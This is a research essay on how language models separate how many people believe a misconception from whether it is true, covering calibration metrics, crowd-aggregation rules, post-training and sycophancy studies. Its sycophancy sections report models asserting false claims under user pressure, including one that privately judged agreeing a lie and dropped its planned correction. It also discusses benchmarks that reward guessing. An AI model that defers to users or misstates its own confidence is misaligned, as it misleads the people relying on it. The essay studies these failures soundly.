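A model can deny the brain myth, correctly report that 60% of people believe it, and still answer "60%" when a user asks how likely the myth is to be true, though the answer should be close to 0%. This answer is poorly calibrated if calibration means matching the truth, but researchers also use the word for matching the frequencies in a text, and a model cannot do both when a misconception is popular.

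### Calibrated to the text or to the truth

A model is calibrated to its text if the continuations it gives a 60% probability follow 60% of the time, and calibrated to the truth if 60% of the claims it gives a 60% probability are true. Text prediction trains a model only towards the first kind of calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models usually achieve it. If a model gave too much probability to some group of continuations, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss, and training tends to find such simple improvements.

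Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from words to meanings. They ask a model the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and group the answers that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They take the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a base model were 70% confident on many questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by making its most common answer to each slightly less likely. To do that, it needs to be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer.

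Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the theory, because a model can't easily predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

In these tests, the model's confidence matched both the answer keys and the training text. That can happen only where the text is mostly right, as it probably is on trivia and school mathematics. Suppose a test has 100 popular myths, and the training text affirms each of them 60% of the time. A model that gives each myth a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated to the text, but its confidence is 60 percentage points too high because all the myths are false.

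Krestnikov's small models depend on their training text in the same way. A model with 86 million parameters, trained on arithmetic text without any false rule, gave correct solutions 99.7% of the probability. When the text contained as many false solutions as correct ones for the same problems, that share fell to between 51 and 56%.

When post-training lowers the model's probability of "yes" on the brain myth from 60% to 1%, the model becomes better calibrated to the truth, although its probability becomes a less accurate estimate of how often "yes" is the answer in its training text.

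### Scoring a stated confidence

The Brier score measures how far a stated confidence is from the truth. If *q* is the confidence and *a* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the score is

(*q* − *a*)²,

and lower is better. If claims of a certain kind are true with probability *p*, the average score for answering *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on the answer, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by stating the real probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which is −log *q* for a true claim and −log(1 − *q*) for a false one.

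For a false claim the Brier score is simply *q*². The table shows what happens to a model that states prevalence as its confidence.

| | False belief held by 2% | False belief held by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0004 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| False claims needed to expose the error | 149 | 4 |

On this claim, the Brier score penalty for giving the survey figure as the model's confidence is 900 times as large. It is also higher than the 0.25 the model would get for answering "50%", which amounts to saying it doesn't know.

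The last row gives the number of claims a tester would need. If a model gives each claim a 2% chance of being true, and those probabilities are accurate and the claims independent, the probability that all *n* claims are false is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 149 claims. For claims given a 60% chance, the probability is 0.4ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at four claims.

Most studies instead report the expected calibration error. The tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a test has 95 false claims that 2% of people believe and five that 60% believe. A model that gives prevalence as its confidence in every claim has a calibration error of 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.049, and an average Brier score of 0.018. Most testers would call that model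 well calibrated, although it has confused how many people believe each claim with how likely the claim is to be true.

A model that gives the share of people who believe a claim as the probability that it is true can still have no calibration error. Suppose 60% of people believe each of 100 claims, and 60 of the claims are true. A model that answers "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that gave the true claims probabilities near 100% and the false ones near 0% would score close to 0. Testers therefore need the Brier score as well as the calibration error.

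### When prevalence is evidence

A model should not always ignore what people believe. Bayes' rule gives the weight that their opinions deserve:

new odds = old odds × *P*(these opinions if the claim is true) / *P*(these opinions if it is false).

Here is an invented case in which a 2% minority should change the model's mind. The model gives a 10% chance that a factory dumped waste in a river one night. An investigator asks 100 people who live nearby, and two say they saw it. If the factory did it, each resident had a 2% chance of seeing and reporting it, since most were asleep. If it did not, each had a 0.1% chance of making a false report. The ratio is

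(0.02/0.001)² × (0.98/0.999)⁹⁸ ≈ 400 × 0.152 ≈ 61.

The old odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are about 6.8 to 1, and the model should raise its confidence from 10% to 87%. The 98 people who saw nothing count only slightly against the claim, because few of them would have seen anything whether or not it was true.

The two witnesses must be independent. If one only repeated the other's story, the investigator in effect has a single report from 99 sources, so the ratio falls to about 3 and the confidence to 25%.

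The 2% of respondents who say that the Earth is flat should not raise the model's confidence that it is, because they haven't seen anything that other people have missed. If the Earth were flat, navigators and surveyors would have noticed, and many more than 2% of people would know. A figure as low as 2% is therefore much less likely on a flat Earth than on a round one, which puts the likelihood ratio far below 1. Even if about 2% would say this whatever the Earth's shape, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

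A majority can be just as uninformative. Most people who believe the brain myth picked it up from other people, and would have done so whether or not it was true. If sixty per cent of neuroscientists believed it, that would be some evidence for it. When the evidence has not settled a question, a split among specialists who have examined it is a reasonable guide to how uncertain a model should be, and even a small minority of them deserves weight if it has data that the others lack.

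A model must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, since it may have read the papers on which the specialists base their opinions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) describe a human version of this mistake in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They asked art professionals to price modern works. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price, and a vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Douven (2026) writes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that a crowd needs weakly correlated errors, not merely a wide spread of estimates.

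### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues found a way to use people's beliefs about each other to correct a mistaken majority. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to make this mistake, so they also predict a large "yes" vote. As a result, "no" gets more votes than predicted, and "no" is correct. When the same people are asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" gets more votes than predicted, and "yes" is correct.

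Votes and confidence alone cannot do this reliably, even if everyone reasons perfectly. To prove it, Prelec and colleagues built two imaginary cases with the same votes and confidences but opposite correct answers. In the Philadelphia case, people know that two thirds of them would lean towards "yes" if the city were not the capital and 20 in 21 if it were, but they don't know whether it is. Before considering their own hunch, they give "yes" a probability of 7/12. In the Columbia case, one sixth would lean towards "yes" if the city were not the capital and two thirds if it were, and the starting probability of "yes" is 1/3. Bayes' rule then gives the following figures.

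| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of a "yes" voter in "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of a "no" voter in "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

Only the predictions differ between the two cases, and they give the right answer in both. Prelec told MIT News (*Better wisdom from crowds*) that, very roughly, people who expect to be in the minority "deserve some extra attention".

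With real respondents, the method's gains were useful but uneven. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Where the researchers had also measured confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

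The method suits the brain myth. Suppose, with invented predictions, that the 60% who believe it expect 85% of people to agree, and that the other 40% expect 65% to believe it. The average prediction is 77%, but only 60% believe the myth, so the method picks "no". But the method can go badly wrong on a very rare belief. If people predict on average that 1% will say the Earth is flat, and jokers help push the survey figure to 2%, "flat" is the surprisingly popular answer. Real surveys could easily produce this result, although ideal respondents would not.

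### Polls of language models

A model resembles the informed minority in the Philadelphia example when it denies a myth but reports that most people believe it, so researchers have tried the surprisingly popular rule on language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters yes-or-no questions, 25 times each. They compared five ways of combining the answers, including majority votes, votes weighted by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 35 very hard exam questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, but on the other sets of questions it did no better than chance. The 80% is imprecise because it comes from only 35 questions, but a rule isn't reliable if its errors change direction from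 one test to another.

The rule fails if no respondent both knows the truth and expects to be outvoted, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. When several models got a problem wrong in one collection of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models even agreed more often than chance when they had to choose one of four letters after reading a string of random characters, a task with no correct answer.

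The models predicted how other models would vote much better than they judged whether their own answers were right. Their stated confidence followed the expected agreement almost as closely as it followed accuracy. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that models confuse popularity with truth when they say how sure they are. However, the prompt asked what percentage of *language models* would say yes, so the result concerns popularity among models, not among the public.

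In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the surprisingly popular rule and related methods with four models and 871 questions about code. All the methods were about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, but the related methods reduced calibration error by 21 to 32%. Liu suggests that they pull extreme confidences towards the middle, which slightly reduces accuracy but corrects overconfidence.

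An older result is more favourable. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to the text of single models and improved the accuracy of GPT-2 or LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points. In some cases it did not help. Both models are long out of date, and TruthfulQA contains clues to its answers.

Agreement between models is a better sign that an answer is correct when their errors differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models chose among 12 solutions that one strong model had written to each problem. The panel was the best practical way to pick the correct solution on every test that still had room for improvement. A wrong answer attracts few votes when models make unrelated mistakes, but models are likely to share a popular misconception.

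### What post-training does to confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare the probability the model gave each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was correct. The base model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning the probabilities matched the results less closely. Because the comparison was with correct answers, it shows that the model became less calibrated to the truth, not just that it moved away from the text.

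Even a reward that perfectly tracks the truth can have this effect. Suppose a model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and on questions of this kind A is right 70% of the time. The average reward is then 0.7 for choosing A and 0.3 for choosing B. By the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, which raises its probability to 99%. Always choosing A earns the highest average reward, but A is still right only 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found this loss of calibration more widely, since the post-trained models they tested were not reliably calibrated in any style of answering.

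Developers can repair much of this damage. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained with DPO had a calibration error of 0.195. Changing its temperature reduced the error to 0.113, and fine-tuning designed for calibration reduced it to 0.024. But when the researchers trained a model on calibration error alone, the error fell almost to zero only because the model had begun to guess, with an accuracy of 25%.

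All of these results are about the answer distribution. The confidence a model states in words is separate, and it can be poorly calibrated before post-training too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence on questions that require several facts. Its calibration error was 0.53, and it answered only 39.7% of the questions correctly. To state its confidence, a model must turn its uncertainty into a number, and text prediction gives it little practice at that.

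Newer models have this problem too. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports calibration errors between 0.27 and 0.62 for the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano when they judged humour in one set of texts and emotion in another. A simple correction fitted to labelled examples reduced these errors to about 0.03 or less. For the humour ratings, the corrected confidence matched accuracy on average but did little to separate correct ratings from incorrect ones. The Brier scores were still around 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time. These tasks depend on taste, so the figures may not apply to questions of fact.

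### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence accurately, by subtracting a Brier score from the usual reward for a correct answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* in that answer, and earns

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

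The logarithmic score would not have this second property. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0% would score 0, so the model could do better by being wrong on purpose.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of these so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

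| Version of the model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

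The ordinary reward improved calibration on questions like those in the training but worsened it on the other sets. The combined reward improved calibration on both, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, its calibration error on similar problems was 0.10 with the combined reward, compared with 0.26 with the ordinary one. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model was small. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the method by also using confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

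None of these tests covered popular misconceptions, but the formula shows how the reward would affect the model's confidence. Suppose the model correctly denies a false claim but takes its confidence from the survey. On the brain myth, it would say "no" with 40% confidence and earn 0.64, when high confidence would earn nearly 1, so training would push its confidence up strongly. On the flat Earth, it would say "no" with 98% confidence and earn 0.9996, so training would barely change its confidence. The reward also depends on the answer key, so if the key gave "yes" for the brain myth, training would make the model confident in the myth.

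### Tests that reward guessing

A model that is unsure can also say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the usual tests discourage this because, like rewards from an answer key, they give it the same 0 as a wrong answer. They compare two models that know the same things, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses ranks higher on nearly every leaderboard. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

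"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is mainly about obscure facts, not myths. It estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. Post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason not to teach it.

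Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). For a model whose answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

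The proposal changes how tests are graded, but developers can also use the same idea in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a separate reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Abstaining keeps a model from asserting a popular falsehood only if the model has low confidence in it. A model that based its confidence on surveys would be 60% sure of the brain myth. It would assert the myth if it had to be at least 50% sure to answer, and say "I don't know" if it had to be 75% sure, though the evidence justifies a firm "no". The same model would be 98% sure that the Earth is round, so it would answer that question correctly even if it had to be 90% sure.

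## Situations in which the separation breaks down

A model that denies the brain myth when asked a neutral question may answer differently once a user has said "I think we use only 10% of our brains". It may defer to the user and assert the myth, or it may overcorrect and deny that the user believes it.

| Model | "Is it true?" | "Do I believe it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps truth and belief apart | no | yes |
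| Defers to the user | yes | yes |
| Overcorrects | no | no |

A deferential model would get full marks on a test that asked only about the user's belief, as would an overcorrecting model on a test that asked only about the brain. Most studies test for only one of these errors, so a model that does well in one study may do badly in another.

### When the user states the misconception

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, using open-ended questions from TruthfulQA and a trivia collection. In one version of the prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". This weak hint lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust.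 In another test, the user said that an answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the wrong name in their analysis, although they could identify the right poet when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain all of these errors.

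Preference training probably contributes to the breakdown. Raters can reward a myth because they believe it themselves, but they may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest: no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers. People usually chose a correction over a well-written answer confirming a user's misconception, but not reliably. The same training could therefore make a model assert a myth less often in response to neutral questions, but more often to users who already believe it.

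Those assistants are long out of date, but much newer models still have the problem. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 100 questions that assume something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Another language model played a user who was sure of the false claim, never gave in, and made a new argument in every message. Each conversation ended after 25 replies from the tested model, or earlier if it "collapsed", the paper's term for asserting the claim in its own voice without qualification.

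| Model | Collapsed within 5 replies | Within 10 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These figures include the 2 to 8% of questions on which the model failed to state the correction even in its first reply. A test that stopped after one reply would have found only these failures. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which could have biased its own score, though a human checker agreed with 86% of its verdicts on a sample of these conversations. The simulated user was far more stubborn than most people, so the table shows what happens under sustained pressure rather than how often ordinary users get a false answer.

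Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 50 to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on its twelfth reply. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, which the reply left out. Evidently the model could still produce the truth when it asserted the falsehood. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, in 44.3% of the turns that used them. However, the simulated user chose its tactics to suit the conversation, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

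A model can also yield to the user without asserting anything false, by leaving out the correction. Tang and colleagues therefore recorded separately whether each reply still contained it. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect with 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from Chinese web searches. They asked DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", first without a hint and then after the user had stated the wrong answer as a belief.

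Accuracy fell in five of six settings, by at most 5.2 percentage points, but many more individual answers changed. When DeepSeek answered without reasoning first, 12.1% of its correct answers became wrong and another 18.4% became "uncertain". Many wrong or uncertain answers must also have become correct, even though the user had suggested the opposite, because overall accuracy fell so little. So probably only some of the answers changed out of deference to the user, and others changed simply because the prompt was different.

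Reasoning made correct answers less likely to become uncertain in all three models, but it also made uncertain answers more likely to become wrong. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers changed to the user's error. Instructions to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not help DeepSeek or Doubao, and they sometimes made correct answers uncertain. If a model changed its answer on the brain myth from "no" to "uncertain", its assertion rate would stay at zero, but its stated confidence would be much less accurate.

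None of these studies measured a model's estimate of how many other people share the user's belief, so they don't show whether a model that defers to the user also raises that estimate.

### Local beliefs and conspiracy questionnaires

A model might also defer to a belief that is common among speakers of the user's language, but the evidence on this is thin. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of health questions, reports that all models had their lowest honesty scores in languages with relatively little training text, but this may be because the models understand those languages less well. Neither this test nor the Chinese one compared the models' errors with local surveys of belief. A better test would take a false claim that 60% of people believe in one country and 2% in another, and ask about it in each country's language. The model should give the same verdict in both languages but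 report different prevalences.

Researchers have also given models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure belief in conspiracies. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) asked versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Mistral to rate 126 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The models averaged 3.8 on statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 on statements that nothing happens by coincidence, but 2.2 on statements about UFOs and aliens. Qwen3 agreed least, and a version of Gemma with its safeguards removed agreed more than the others.

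Corso and colleagues describe their method as asking a model to predict how an individual would respond. If so, moderate agreement can be an accurate answer, even though it looks like an assertion of a conspiracy theory. People also agree moderately that the truth is hidden from the public, and the three ordinary models resembled them on those statements. Many such statements are too vague to be plainly false, since governments do keep some secrets. Corso and colleagues speculate that the score for UFOs was low because developers have trained the models more heavily against specific theories than against general suspicion.

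Corso and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people of a given age, sex, race, affluence and political orientation. The effects were uneven, and the researchers interpret them as demographic bias in the models. Adding a few conspiracy beliefs to the prompt easily moved the answers towards conspiracy. Here too the prompt asked for somebody else's opinion, so the models agreed partly because they were following the instruction. To find out whether a persona changes what a model asserts, a study would have to present the same description as a description of the *user* and then ask the model which statements are true.

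### A false belief attributed to the model itself

The informal 2026 research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an unusually direct test of the separation, in which Qwen3-32B was trained on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating both that Qwen3 believes some claim and that the claim is false. In one set, Qwen3 supposedly believed that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it uses zinc. A model that kept the fact separate from the belief would learn that Qwen3 makes this mistake and would still answer "zinc".

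The researchers then asked eight questions about Qwen3's supposed error and eight about the subject itself, four times each, under different opening instructions. Some instructions told the model that it was Qwen3, another told it that it was Claude, and one asked it to play Qwen3 as convincingly as it could. If the model had come to accept the claim, it would assert it under every name, but if it was predicting what Qwen3 would say, it should assert it mainly when told that it was Qwen3.

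Under all the instructions, the model learned that Qwen3 makes the mistake. For most of the harmless claims, it asserted the claim itself more often when told that it was Qwen3 than when told that it was Claude, and most often when asked to play Qwen3. So a report about who believes something did affect what the model said was true, at least in the believer's role. The effect was smaller for dangerous claims, such as that a highly toxic nickel compound forms only under industrial conditions. It also took more than 3,000 training steps to appear when the model reasoned before answering, compared with about 500 when it did not.

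The claim most relevant to popular misconceptions is that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The model gave this false answer as often when told it was Claude as when told it was Qwen3. The note points out that the model must already have seen this famous myth in its original training. Thousands of further mentions may have made the model more likely to repeat the myth in general, even though each document called it false. That would be a reason not to correct a popular belief with documents that keep repeating it, but the evidence comes from a single claim.

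When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model again learned that Qwen3 makes the mistake, but it did not assert the claim under any name. Reading about a false belief is therefore not enough to make this model adopt it. However, the prompts held at most 30,000 tokens, or about 30 documents of average length, so the two experiments differed in the amount of text as well as the method. The researchers also admit that pasting many documents into a user's message was a crude method.

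Their more basic reservation about the training result is that a model told "You are Qwen3" may take this as an instruction to play the Qwen3 described in the documents, as other models play Darwin. They think this explanation is very plausible, and suggest training the identity into the model and then testing it without any opening instruction. The weaker effect for dangerous claims could mean that the model's concern for users limits how far it plays the role, or that those claims were less believable. They regard the experiment as a negative result overall because they had thought a much stronger effect was possible.

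### When the model denies that the user believes it

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test for overcorrection, and a journal published a later version in 2025. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the researchers took 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half altered to be false, and turned each into 13 kinds of question. Some questions ask whether the sentence is true. Others state that the user or a third person believes the sentence, then ask whether that person believes it. Some involve layers such as "James knows that Mary knows".

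The simplest belief question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. James Zou, the senior researcher, gave the example of a user who claims to believe a myth about the brain. The model may reply with something like "you don't really believe that humans use 10% of the brain".

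The models did far better when somebody else held the false belief. Newer ones correctly confirmed what "James" or "Mary" believed 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the user. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, only slightly better than the 38.6% for older models. For a third person's beliefs, the loss of accuracy fell from 15.5% in older models to 1.6% in newer ones.

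Asking "Do I *really* believe that X?" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan suggests that models may be matching superficial patterns. But in everyday speech, "Do I really believe that?" can be an invitation to think again, so some of the answers marked wrong may reflect a reasonable reading of an odd question.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the simple test on ten open models, including several from the newer Qwen 3.5 family. The table's last column gives the results after they told the models that their job was not to check facts.

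| Model | True belief confirmed | False belief confirmed | False belief, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |

The newest models in the table did worst, so the error has not disappeared with time. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed commercial models, so it is unclear whether the strongest of those still make the error.

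The last column suggests that the models can confirm a false belief but often fail to because they take the question as a request to check the claim. In a sample of written reasoning, answers that checked the facts were right about false beliefs only 25.1% of the time, while the rest were right 75.8% of the time. Instructing the models to check facts lowered accuracy further. The effect of the user's verb also fits this explanation. With "I vaguely remember that X", the models did 50 percentage points better when X was true than when it was false. With "I seriously doubt that X", they did 14 points worse when X was true, as expected if they were answering whether the doubt was justified.

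Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention from the answer to the words of the claim in Llama 3.1 8B. The model then confirmed 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, while its accuracy in identifying false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. This suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separable inside the network, but the same change produced little or no improvement in the other nine models.

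Other evidence also suggests that models can represent people who believe false things. When Zheng and colleagues described a speaker who rejected a claim that her own evidence supported, the models predicted that she would say what she believed and deny the claim, even when she was wrong. The question "How many Americans believe the brain myth?" is also about third parties, so overcorrection towards a user is only weak evidence that a model would answer it wrongly.

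### How to mention a false view without asserting it

Zou points out that a tutor needs to know what a student believes in order to correct it. Similarly, a note-taking program should record what somebody said even if it is untrue. Confirming that someone holds a belief is often useful, but the instruction that fixed overcorrection in the tests would be a poor general rule. Nguyen and Salim warn that people could use it to suppress legitimate corrections. In ordinary conversation, a model can usually confirm that someone holds a belief and also correct it, for example by replying "Yes, you've said that you believe it, but it's false."

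What the model should mention depends on the question. If a user asks whether people use only 10% of their brains, the reply should begin with "no". The model can accurately add that most people in one American poll believed the myth, which may help a user who is embarrassed at having believed it too. If the user asks only how many people believe the myth, the percentage answers the question. It is sensible to add a short reminder that the myth is false if the user may not know, but a researcher compiling survey results doesn't need one.

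There should be a better reason for mentioning a rare false belief than a common one, because the user is less likely to have encountered or to hold the rare one. Someone who asks how pilots plan long flights gains nothing from hearing that a few people think the Earth is flat. The remark could even suggest that the shape of the Earth is in dispute, because speakers normally mention what is relevant. The topic matters as well as the prevalence of the belief, so the same remark would be informative in an answer about conspiracy theories.

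The phrase "some people believe" is true of both running examples but gives the user very little information about either. It makes belief in a flat Earth sound more common than it is, and belief in the brain myth sound less common. "About 2% of Americans in a 2018 poll" is better because the user can check it and see how small the group is. An exact figure does not make the belief more credible, provided the model also states whether the claim is true.

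To test whether a phrase such as "many people believe it" is evasive, one can delete it and see whether the reply still answers the question. "No, though many people believe it" still contains "no" after the deletion. "Many people believe it, while others disagree" has no other content, so it doesn't answer a question that has an answer, though Lin and colleagues' scoring would still count it as truthful. The same sentence can be a fair answer when specialists disagree about a question that the evidence has not settled.

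The choice of verb also matters. "Most people believe that we use 10% of our brains" reports an opinion, but "most people know" or "most people have noticed" also asserts that the opinion is correct. Dolan reports that the models in the belief study often missed this feature of "know" and rarely pointed out the contradiction when a prompt said that somebody knew a false claim. A model with that weakness could quote the right percentage but assert the myth by using the wrong verb.
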